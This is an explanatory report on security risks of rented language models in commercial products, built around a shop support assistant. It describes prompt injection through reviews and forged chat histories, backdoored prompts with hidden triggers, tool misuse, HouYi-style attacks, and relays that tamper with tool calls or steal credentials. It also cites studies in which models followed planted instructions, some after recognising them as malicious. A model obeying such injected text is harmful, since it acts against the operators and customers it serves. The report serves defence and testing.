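# Security risks of large language models used as services and built into commercial products

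## Language models as services and as parts of products

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues the text it is given. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that most organisations probably cannot afford to train one from scratch. Many rent instead. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its own machines and sells access through a programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another over a network. A model offered this way is a model service. The company that rents it, the integrator, writes ordinary software around it and offers the result as its own product, such as a coding assistant or a support chat.

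Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *TrojLLM* that companies were increasingly using language models as services and interface tools, while the security implications remained "insufficiently examined". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems with a glossary that settles much of the vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues stress that with generative models, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. Anyone judging the security of such a product therefore needs to know who controls each part.

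### One request, from complaint to refund

For example, a web shop that sells kitchen goods might run its support assistant on a rented model. The assistant reads the shop's product pages, including customer reviews, looks up orders, and can refund up to $200 without staff approval. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The shop's server receives the message and assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives to produce its answer. The context starts with the system prompt, which gives the shop's standing instructions in plain English, such as to be polite and refund damaged goods. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the conversation so far. The server also searches the shop's pages for anything relevant to the kettle and adds what it finds, here the product page and some reviews. Engineers call this last step retrieval-augmented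 generation, and it lets a product use current documents without retraining the model.

The context then leaves the local systems. It may go straight to the provider or through a relay (or router), a third party that forwards requests to one or more providers and returns the answers. The relay can read both the requests and the answers, and nothing in the basic arrangement stops it from changing them. Debar and colleagues already considered an adversary between user and model who could alter the input to bypass safeguards or trigger behaviour planted earlier.

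The provider runs the model on the context and returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its details, such as an order lookup with an order number. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the shop's code parses the tool call, runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the provider. The next output is another tool call, for a refund of $38, which the shop's code pays. The third output is a message to the customer. In this design, one complaint has produced three requests. Each carried the system prompt and the reviews through the relay to the provider, and the last two also carried the customer's order details.

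| Part of the path | Who controls it | What that control allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer | Any wording, over as many tries as the shop permits |
| System prompt | The shop, sometimes starting from a template by someone else | Setting the assistant's standing instructions |
| Product pages | The shop and its suppliers | Putting text into the context of anyone who asks about the product |
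| Reviews | Anyone the shop lets post one | The same, without any business relationship |
| Relay | A third party | Reading and changing requests, answers and tool calls |
| Model | The provider | Choosing the training, the version and the filters |
| Lookup and refund functions | The shop | Deciding what a tool call can actually do |
| Display of the reply | The shop | Deciding whether links or images in the output become live |

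The system prompt and the reviews come from very different authors, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software splits text. Simon Willison (2025), in his series of posts *Prompt injection*, writes that any difference between instructions and user input "is flattened down to that sequence of integers". Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the vulnerabilities in language model applications to this missing separation. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

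Providers try to restore the separation by tagging text as system prompt, user message or model output, and by training their models to treat these sources differently. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith use the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the users. The model should also consider the interests of third parties in the conversation, but they are not principals. In the shop example, the shop is an operator, the customer is a user, and the reviewer is a third party with no standing to instruct the assistant. Anthropic trains the model towards this behaviour, but Askell and Carlsmith concede that it might not always behave as intended.

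Experiments suggest that the tags are a weak barrier. Willison (2026) describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on whether models can tell their own privileged text from untrusted input. The researchers found that the style of a passage strongly affects which role the model assigns to it. When they reworded injected text so that it no longer had the style of the role it was imitating, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, according to the passage Willison quotes, even though the two versions meant the same to a human reader. A model may therefore give a review some of the authority of a system message just because it sounds like one.

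### Adversarial inputs and Trojans

An adversarial input is input that an attacker has crafted to make an unmodified model produce an output the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker posts a review of the kettle, formatted like a notice from the shop's management, which states that every order for this product qualifies for a refund. The attacker has not changed the model, the system prompt or the code, and has only written a review, which the shop invites people to do. The review reaches the model when the search step pastes it into a customer's context. Instructions that reach a model inside content it reads as data are called an indirect prompt injection.

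In a Trojan, or backdoor, attack, someone alters the model, the prompt or an add-on in advance so that it behaves normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The behaviour that the trigger sets off is called the payload. Suppose the shop's developer copied the system prompt from a prompt-sharing site, and its author had worded it so that any complaint containing the word "heron" counts as proven damage. The assistant handles complaints correctly for months. Then the prompt's author orders an expensive pan, submits a complaint containing the word "heron", and receives $200.

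A prompt can carry a Trojan because it stays the same from one request to the next. Xue and colleagues, who planted Trojans in prompts for text classification, describe a prompt that is fixed for a task as in effect an extension of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. The integrator can at least read the prompt, but not the parameters of a rented model, which could also contain a Trojan.

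The two kinds of attack require different repairs. Debar and colleagues separate attacks at training time, which change the model permanently, from attacks at the time of use, which affect the output in a session without changing the model. The shop can end the review attack by deleting the hostile review. A Trojan in the system prompt stays until the shop replaces the prompt, and only the provider can repair an alteration to the model's parameters. Debar and colleagues also note that a backdoor can respond to features that occur naturally in what users write, so an innocent customer might set it off without the attacker being present.

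The literature uses "trigger" a little more loosely than this. Xue and colleagues also search for a "universal trigger", a word or short phrase that pushes an unmodified model towards the attacker's chosen answer across many inputs. Such a phrase is an adversarial input as long as nobody has altered anything beforehand. They then add words to the prompt to strengthen the effect, which makes the attack a Trojan.

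### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers score a Trojan on two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the system handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and for a Trojan each attempt is an input with the trigger added. If the shop's assistant decides 940 of 1,000 ordinary complaints correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. If a tester then adds the trigger to 200 complaints that deserve no refund and the assistant pays refunds on 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. The tester must exclude complaints that deserve a refund, because otherwise refunds the shop owed anyway would count as successful attacks.

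A useful Trojan has both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Under the NIST glossary's definition, the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that the Trojan neither degrades ordinary performance nor makes users suspicious. Xue and colleagues tested attacks on RoBERTa-large, a language model much smaller than today's commercial ones, using it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When they searched only for a prompt and kept an arbitrary rare trigger, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time, but clean accuracy was 47.3%, slightly worse than chance. Any developer who tried that prompt on a few dozen examples would reject it. The researchers' full method reached 96.7% attack success with 93.7% clean accuracy, which is high enough for a prompt to pass an ordinary quality check.

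The integrator can measure clean accuracy, but a good score provides almost no evidence about whether the model contains a Trojan. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the attacker has kept secret.

A low attack success rate means little unless one knows how many attempts the tester made and whether the attacks took the defence into account. If each variant of an attack has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 variants has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test, can also produce a very different success rate from a fixed list of known attacks. Willison summarises an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these defences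 had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

### Who can look inside the model

White-box access means having the model's weights, or parameters. Someone who has them can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use this to guide a search for attacks or to examine the model for planted behaviour. Black-box access means being able only to send queries and observe the responses. Vassilev and colleagues note that some interfaces return the probabilities behind an output, which gives an attacker or a tester more information, while others return only the output itself.

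An integrator that rents its model has black-box access, because the provider keeps the weights and sells the use of them. The integrator also usually knows little about how the model was built. Debar and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, for which OpenAI declined to publish the architecture, the hardware or the way it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API, so an integrator can change weights it never sees. An integrator gets white-box access if it downloads a model whose developer has released the weights and runs it in-house, but it then takes over much of the provider's job.

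The shop can read every line of its own system prompt, refund code and logs, but it can only study the model by sending it queries and reading the answers. Security researchers call this position grey-box, because the shop has full sight of some parts of the product and cannot see inside others.

Outside attackers also cannot see a closed model's internal calculations, but they can search for a hostile phrase on a model with public weights, where those calculations are available, and then try the phrase on the closed model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, phrases found this way carry over to other models, so openly released models are a practical starting point for attacks on services that offer only an API. A shop that rents a closed model may therefore face attacks that it cannot develop or test for in the same way.

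### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison (2024) complained of seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in a post titled *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by what the attacker targets. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. By Willison's definition, an attack that doesn't join untrusted text to trusted text is not prompt injection.

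In the shop example, prompt injection is an attack by an outsider on the integrator. The outsider could be the reviewer who writes a fake management notice or a customer who types a message meant to override the refund policy. Vassilev and colleagues call the customer's attack direct prompt injection because the attacker is the person using the product. Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get around the provider's rules, such as by talking the kettle assistant into explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. That doesn't put the shop's money at risk, but it may harm its reputation.

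The difference affects who can be expected to stop the attack. A provider can train its model to refuse to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals in every product at once, since hardly any integrator wants them. It cannot train the model to refuse refunds, because this assistant is meant to give them, including a $38 refund for a kettle. Whether a refund is legitimate depends on the shop's orders and policies, which the provider knows only from what the shop puts in the context. Strong resistance to jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a hostile review.

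Even specialists do not agree on how to use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking". In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff admits that he had the distinction wrong when he co-wrote the paper on HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking prompts. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security also complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture. The company sells products in this field, but its complaint is easy to check against vendors' brochures. If the web shop used a filter tested only on jailbreaks, it would not know whether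 the filter could stop the attack in the kettle review.

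## Why the threats grow when a model is built into a product

People can ignore a bad answer from a stand-alone chatbot. But the kitchen shop's assistant reads what strangers write and pays refunds from the shop's account, so a bad output can cost money before anyone notices. Four features of products like this increase the risk. Outsiders' text reaches the model through the same channel as the shop's instructions. The model's output carries the shop's authority. Many other companies use the same model, and often the same plugin, so a flaw in either can affect every company that uses it. The shop also cannot inspect the model it rents.

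### Marking where outside text and code enter

A review of such a product starts by marking every point where text or code from another party gets in. In the shop, the obvious ones are customers' messages, reviews and suppliers' product descriptions. A reviewer can more easily miss the order lookup because its results come from the shop's own database, even though customers typed the names, addresses and delivery notes stored there. Web pages also contain text that visitors never see, such as comments in the code, so the reviewer has to check what the server sends to the model, not just how the page looks in a browser. Code enters through the chat plugin, software libraries and ready-made tools, and a malicious relay could rewrite a refund call on its way back. For each entry point, the reviewer should record who can write there, whether staff check the text first, and which role the text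 carries in the context.

Many developers have left the conversation history unprotected. The product has to resend earlier messages with each request, and some plugins keep those messages in the visitor's browser. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 third-party chatbot plugins, found on 10,417 websites in a crawl from August 2024. The researchers installed each plugin on a test site and watched its network traffic. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, accepted a conversation history from the browser without checking that it was genuine.

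A visitor to one of those sites could edit the request and add replies the chatbot never gave. With seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also add messages in the system role, which the model treats as instructions from the developer. According to Kaya and colleagues, forged conversation histories made unwanted behaviour, such as writing code for the visitor, three to eight times as likely.

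They also tried a mild version on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Simply asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of them. A forged system message raised this to 56%, and a forged assistant message to 55%. Not all of the 8,000 sites are live targets, since only 125 of 200 sites in a spot check had a working chatbot.

Attackers can also reach a chatbot through customer reviews. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the host website into the chatbot's reference material, and none of the 15 separates the owner's text from what visitors post. To measure how often reviews reach the chatbot, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those shops' chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details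 from the reviews. Any reviewer at those 13 shops could therefore put text into the model's context. The true number may be higher, because some chatbots declined to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they receive instructions and data as one sequence. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that developers should try to make it less likely and less harmful.

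Researchers showed early on that commercial products had this weakness. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried known attacks on ten applications. Most failed because some applications treated the user's input as material to analyse rather than a question to answer, while others enforced strict formats or cut off slow responses. The researchers then built HouYi, which uses a language model to infer the instructions in an application's hidden prompt. It composes an input from an ordinary request, a separator that makes the earlier instructions look finished, and the attacker's own question. If the attempt fails, it revises the input and tries again.

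HouYi achieved at least one of five test goals on 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors, including Notion, confirmed the findings. Of the five applications on which it failed, three used models specialised for one kind of task, and a fourth heavily reprocessed the model's output before showing it. The result is stronger evidence of how easily outsiders could redirect these products than of how much harm they could do, because one test goal was to get a sorting program written, and the 31 applications include two general chatbots that Liu and colleagues described as meant to answer users' queries.

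Role tags partly help the model tell instructions from data, but developers can waste that benefit. Kaya and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop with 35 real product pages for water bottles. On one page, they planted a comment directing the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. An innocent customer then asked about the bottle. The researchers ran the test ten times on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

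When the simulated plugin put the retrieved page text in the tool role, which providers train their models to give the least priority, the attack succeeded in 13% of runs with a loosely worded system prompt and 6% with a stricter one. When the plugin appended the same text to the system prompt, the success rates were 41% and 35%, respectively. Seven of the 17 real plugins gave retrieved text the priority of the system role. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the same mistake can expose any model that gives system text priority.

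### Acting with the product's authority

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the product's tools. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule would remove the kitchen shop's refund tool from every conversation whose context includes a review.

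Developers often try to control the model with a stricter system prompt instead. Kaya and colleagues tested how well this works against direct attacks, using three prompts modelled on ones they had found on live sites. A loose prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent. A hardened prompt also told it to refuse tasks outside that role, and a third version explicitly banned coding. The attacker had three goals: to extract the system prompt, to make the chatbot write code, and to misuse a tool that posts short notices to staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The tool was supposed to post to one channel when certain topics came up. The attacker tried to make it post a link of their choice to a channel that the whole organisation reads, as someone might do to steal passwords.

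| Attacker's goal | Role of the injected text | Loose prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, coding banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | User | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Extract the system prompt | Assistant (forged) | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Extract the system prompt | System (forged) | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Get code written | User | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Get code written | Assistant (forged) | 59% | 38% | 15% |
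| Get code written | System (forged) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Misuse the notice tool | User | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Misuse the notice tool | Assistant (forged) | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Misuse the notice tool | System (forged) | 30% | 40% | 60% |

*Average attack success rates in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, with ten runs per model for each combination. The system rows cover only OpenAI's five models, because the other providers accept a single system message.*

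The hardened prompts stopped visitors from getting the chatbot to write code, and almost always stopped them from extracting the system prompt, as long as the plugin kept visitors' text in the user role. They did nothing to stop visitors from misusing the tool, probably because posting notices was part of the chatbot's job, so a rule against unrelated tasks did not apply. When Kaya and colleagues rewrote the tool's own instructions to forbid outside changes, attack success fell by 40% to 75%, but many attacks still worked.

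The averages also hide large differences between providers. With the loose prompt and text in the user role, the tool attack succeeded in 2% of runs on OpenAI's models and in every run on Google's. Anthropic's models resisted the coding attack well, but the tool attack succeeded every time on one of the three, the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. An integrator that chose a model because it resisted one kind of attack could easily end up with one that is vulnerable to another.

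Chatbot tools spread quickly once plugins offered them. The most popular plugin added them in February 2025. By April, Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Forty-two of these used tools that the sites' own developers had defined, for jobs such as tracking orders.

### One flaw in many products

Website owners who install a plugin usually keep its default settings. Of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live sites, 76% were minor variations on the plugin's default templates or other stock texts. An attacker who finds wording that works against one site can therefore expect it to work against others with little change.

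Attacks also carry over between models. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Participants planted instructions in emails, code files or web pages that a model would process during a task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

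The researchers then replayed successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus. An attacker who wants to reach many products would therefore do better to develop attacks on the most resistant model available. The transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another.

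### What the integrator cannot see

A shop that rents a model has no access to its weights, and a plugin can also hide the text that goes into the model. None of the eight plugins that accepted forged histories showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard, and 13 of the 15 that copied website text left the retrieved passages out of their logs. If a hostile review led to a refund, the shop's staff might find only an ordinary question and a payment, with nothing to connect them. With most commercial plugins, the plugin company also holds the account with the model provider, so the shop cannot check the provider's logs either.

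Being able to inspect a model does not make it safer, though. In the competition, models with public weights were generally easier to attack than the closed Claude and GPT models. Access to weights matters most when searching for Trojans. Complete logs of what went into the context would help the shop more against hostile reviews.

### How common hidden instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often web pages already contain instructions for language models. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news stories and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. About 70% were in places that browsers do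 not display, such as a page's metadata and the server headers sent with it.

Most of these instructions had little to do with theft. Khodayari and colleagues classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt automated processing, nearly all by making the model produce garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, and 3,096 were tests to identify bots. An instruction could have more than one purpose. There were 1,521 meant to manipulate reputations, for example by demanding a positive review, and 13 meant to extract secrets. Site operators placed about four-fifths of the instances in the main crawl themselves, while comments and other user posts accounted for 220.

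The researchers also tested whether models would follow the planted instructions. They took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, because removing the page's code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Chatbot plugins typically convert pages to plain text this way. In six runs, the model followed the instruction even after identifying it as malicious.

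These counts are a lower bound, because the search relied on known English phrases and could not cover pages behind a login, where many business assistants work. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The integrator of an assistant that reads the open web should expect it to encounter planted instructions eventually, though most will be crude and directed at other software. A shop that someone has chosen as a target cannot rely on the low rates to judge its own risk.

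### Products with little to lose

These threats matter much less for a narrow product. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant could only answer questions from pages the shop's staff had written, had no access to orders or refunds, and displayed its replies as plain text. A visitor who hijacked it would get some odd replies and free use of a language model. Kaya and colleagues note that most website chatbots could only produce text when their study began in mid-2024, which limited the harm. Free use can still be expensive for a product's developers. Liu and colleagues estimated that someone who constantly abused Parea, a free tool for writing prompts, could cost its developers $259.20 a day at 2023 prices.

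When many products share a model or plugin, a single repair can also protect many of them. Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the plugin developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers, which protected about half of the affected websites without their owners having to do anything. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable because some of its features depend on editing messages, and its developer only added a warning to the logs. Neither developer had acted on the problem with reviews when the study appeared.

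Model providers can also reduce these threats centrally. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, since nobody in the competition had designed attacks against it.

Confirmed prompt injection incidents are also scarcer than the attention to the risk might suggest. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases. Incomplete logs and attacks that leave no trace in the reply could partly explain the low number. Researchers have shown that a single email can extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot,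 so the danger extends beyond small websites. For a text-only assistant on a shop's own pages, however, the evidence supports modest precautions and a spending limit.

### Repeated attempts

A very low success rate gives little protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 0.1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

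An attacker could also post one hostile review at each of 1,000 shops that use the same plugin and have the same 63% chance of at least one success. Each shop would receive only one attempt, so limiting attempts per visitor would not help. If an attacker targets one product, David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

Measured success rates have been well above 0.1%. In the competition, success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace. At 0.5%, an attacker would need 139 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

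Real attempts are not independent either, so the formula's prediction is too low for attackers who learn from failures and too high for those who keep resending a bad attack. An average can also combine easy targets with very hard ones. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and thousands of attempts failed in the other 24. Testers should therefore report results for each harmful action separately.

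### The properties to check

Many of these risks resemble older ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to confused-deputy attacks, compromised plugins to software supply-chain attacks, and runaway use to resource exhaustion. Security teams can therefore reuse much of their existing practice, especially for the parts of the product they control. The table below divides the work into seven properties. It leaves out misinformation because a model can give false answers without any attacker, although OWASP's 2026 list includes it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

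| Property | Meaning | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of the model | The service runs the model that the integrator pays for | Queries to the service, and a trusted copy or reference answers for comparison |
| Integrity of answers in transit | Nobody changes requests, answers or tool calls on the way | Records from both ends of the connection, or signatures from the provider |
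| Absence of planted behaviour | No trigger sets off a hidden payload in the model, prompt or add-ons | Weights for a thorough check of the model; full text and code for prompts and add-ons |
| Resistance to hostile content | Outsiders' text does not redirect the product | A test copy of the product where testers can plant content; queries to the model are enough |
| Confinement of actions | A hijacked model can do only what the integrator has decided to tolerate | The product's code, tool definitions and permissions; no access to the model |
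| Confidentiality | Secrets and customers' data reach only those entitled to them | Several test accounts, full logs and a view of every route by which output leaves |
| Availability and cost | The product stays usable and within budget under hostile use | A test account with spending limits, usage records and permission to run load tests |

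## Checking that the service delivers the model and answers you paid for

The kitchen shop pays for a particular model and expects its answers to arrive unchanged. If the shop buys access through a relay, an ordinary reply doesn't prove that it came from that model or that it wasn't altered. Integrators still have good reasons to use relays. One account covers many providers, traffic can switch to another provider when one fails, and prices are often lower.

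### Why encryption does not protect against a relay

Web encryption (TLS) protects a message between the two ends of a connection. When the shop enters the relay's address in its settings, the relay becomes one of those ends. It decrypts the request, chooses an account with a provider and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The answer returns the same way. Nobody listening on the network can read the traffic on either connection, but the relay has the whole exchange in plain text.

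The relay can therefore send the shop's request to a cheaper model and put the expensive model's name on the answer. It can change a $38 refund to $180, or add a refund that the model never requested. If the context contains a customer's address or a password, the relay can keep a copy, and nothing in the reply would reveal it. It can also overstate how many tokens a request used, because both the usage figures and the bill come from the relay.

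A careful relay can make a changed tool call very hard to notice. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a relay that rewrote code edits on their way to a coding agent fixing bugs in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The relay planted a security flaw in an edit, then sent the altered draft back to the same model to make the surrounding explanation match. On the bugs where the researchers could reliably plant a flaw, the fixes failed a hidden security test in 69% of runs with tampering and 10.5% without. About half of the tampered fixes still passed the project's public tests, a somewhat smaller share than without tampering.

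Training a model to resist prompt injection does not protect against a malicious relay, because the relay changes the answer after the model has produced it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by running 400 malicious samples through a simulated relay. Without extra measures, the agents' own safeguards stopped none of the attacks.

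### Malicious relays on the open market

In April 2026, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reported on 428 relays. The researchers had bought access to 28 from online storefronts, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers connected a coding agent in an isolated test environment to each relay, ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network traffic and file changes. They also let the relays see decoy credentials that would trigger an alert if anyone used them.

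One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen relays, all free, used the decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud service. One free relay emptied a test cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

Two of the nine injecting relays hid their attacks. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without human approval on a project written in the programming languages Rust or Go, so a test with a Python project would have missed it. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

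An honest relay can also pass traffic to a dishonest one. Crosley repeats the paper's example of a developer who buys from a Taobao reseller, which buys from a larger aggregator, which uses the commercial relay OpenRouter. The developer sees only the reseller. To test how easily a dishonest relay could enter such a chain, Liu and colleagues set up relays with deliberately weak security. Strangers' traffic passed through them, including 440 coding sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so simply rewriting a command would have been enough to attack the user's computer.

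### Twenty relays selling current models

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether paying customers get the service they ordered. In October 2026, they tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, they asked the relay and the official API the same 25 questions, five times each. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official model's by more than chance would easily explain.

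The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. With so few relays, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time even if price had no effect, so a low price is only a warning sign. The gap in accuracy between the relays and the official API also varied widely. In the Opus 5 tests, one cheap relay got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the official API. One of the two flagged relays that charged the official price was no longer flagged when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers.

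A flag does not prove that the relay swapped the model. The other flagged relay at the official price reported about 59,500 extra input tokens per Opus request, and its answers referred to disabled tools, as if the model were working inside a coding program. Hidden instructions could explain its lower score just as well as a cheaper model could.

The researchers also checked whether relays enforced a ban on tool use. They included a dummy tool in their requests to Opus 5 and told the API not to allow any tool calls. Four relays returned a total of 30 calls to the dummy tool, 24 of them from a single relay. The official API returned none. The calls were harmless, but a product that runs every tool call it receives would have run them.

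Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. On one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens and three of the relays reported more than 4,400. A hidden system prompt or false accounting could produce such a surplus. At the six relays that let the researchers read their account balance, the charges matched the reported usage at the listed price to the cent. One of these six was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens and could not have detected this by checking the price per token alone.

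Finally, Wu and colleagues requested code and setup instructions and screened 3,332 answers for malicious packages, commands and links. They confirmed no injections.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies covered different markets. Most of the relays in the April study were free, and most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues mainly sampled relays that had an English website, listed public prices and accepted credit cards or PayPal. Neither study included relays sold only to large enterprises.

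Their results on injected code are also less contradictory than they look. Only one of the 28 paid relays in the April study injected code. If the same share of all paid relays did so, about 48% of samples of 20 would contain none that injected code.

The workloads differed even more. Liu and colleagues used an agent that installed software and ran commands, and its traffic contained credentials that a thief could steal. Wu and colleagues sent separate questions that contained no secrets, and they never ran the tool calls that came back. A relay that attacks only unsupervised coding sessions would not have attacked that traffic. The kitchen shop's assistant falls between the two, because it handles customers' data and pays refunds but runs no commands on anyone's computer.

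Wu and colleagues keep the names of the relays private, so the shop cannot look up its own supplier and has to run its own test.

### Testing a relay

The method that Wu and colleagues used needs no cooperation from the relay, only an account there and another with the official provider.

1. Choose questions that the official model answers reliably and cheaper models usually get wrong. Wu and colleagues tried each candidate question three times on every model. They kept it if the official model was right at least twice and at least two of three cheaper models were wrong at least twice.
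2. Send the same questions to the relay and the official API on the same day with the same settings. Record timeouts and other failed requests separately from wrong answers, and calculate the scores with and without refusals.
3. Compare the two scores with a statistical test, such as Fisher's exact test, using a threshold set in advance. A tester who checks many relays needs a stricter threshold, or some honest ones will fail by chance.
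4. Include a harmless tool, forbid its use and look for calls to it. Do not run any command or tool call that comes back.
5. Compare the input-token counts for identical requests. Read the account balance before and after the test, and check the difference against the reported usage at the listed prices.
6. Repeat the test a few weeks later with fresh answers from the official API.

Repeating the test matters because relays change. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days. They flagged nine both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Some of the changes were probably noise, since three of the five combinations flagged only the first time had been flagged for gaps of less than nine percentage points. But one relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and scored about 25 points below it in the second.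 Some of its answers to the same question incorrectly stated that Super Bowl LX had not happened yet, while others were correct. A relay that had started sending some of its traffic to an older model would produce this pattern.

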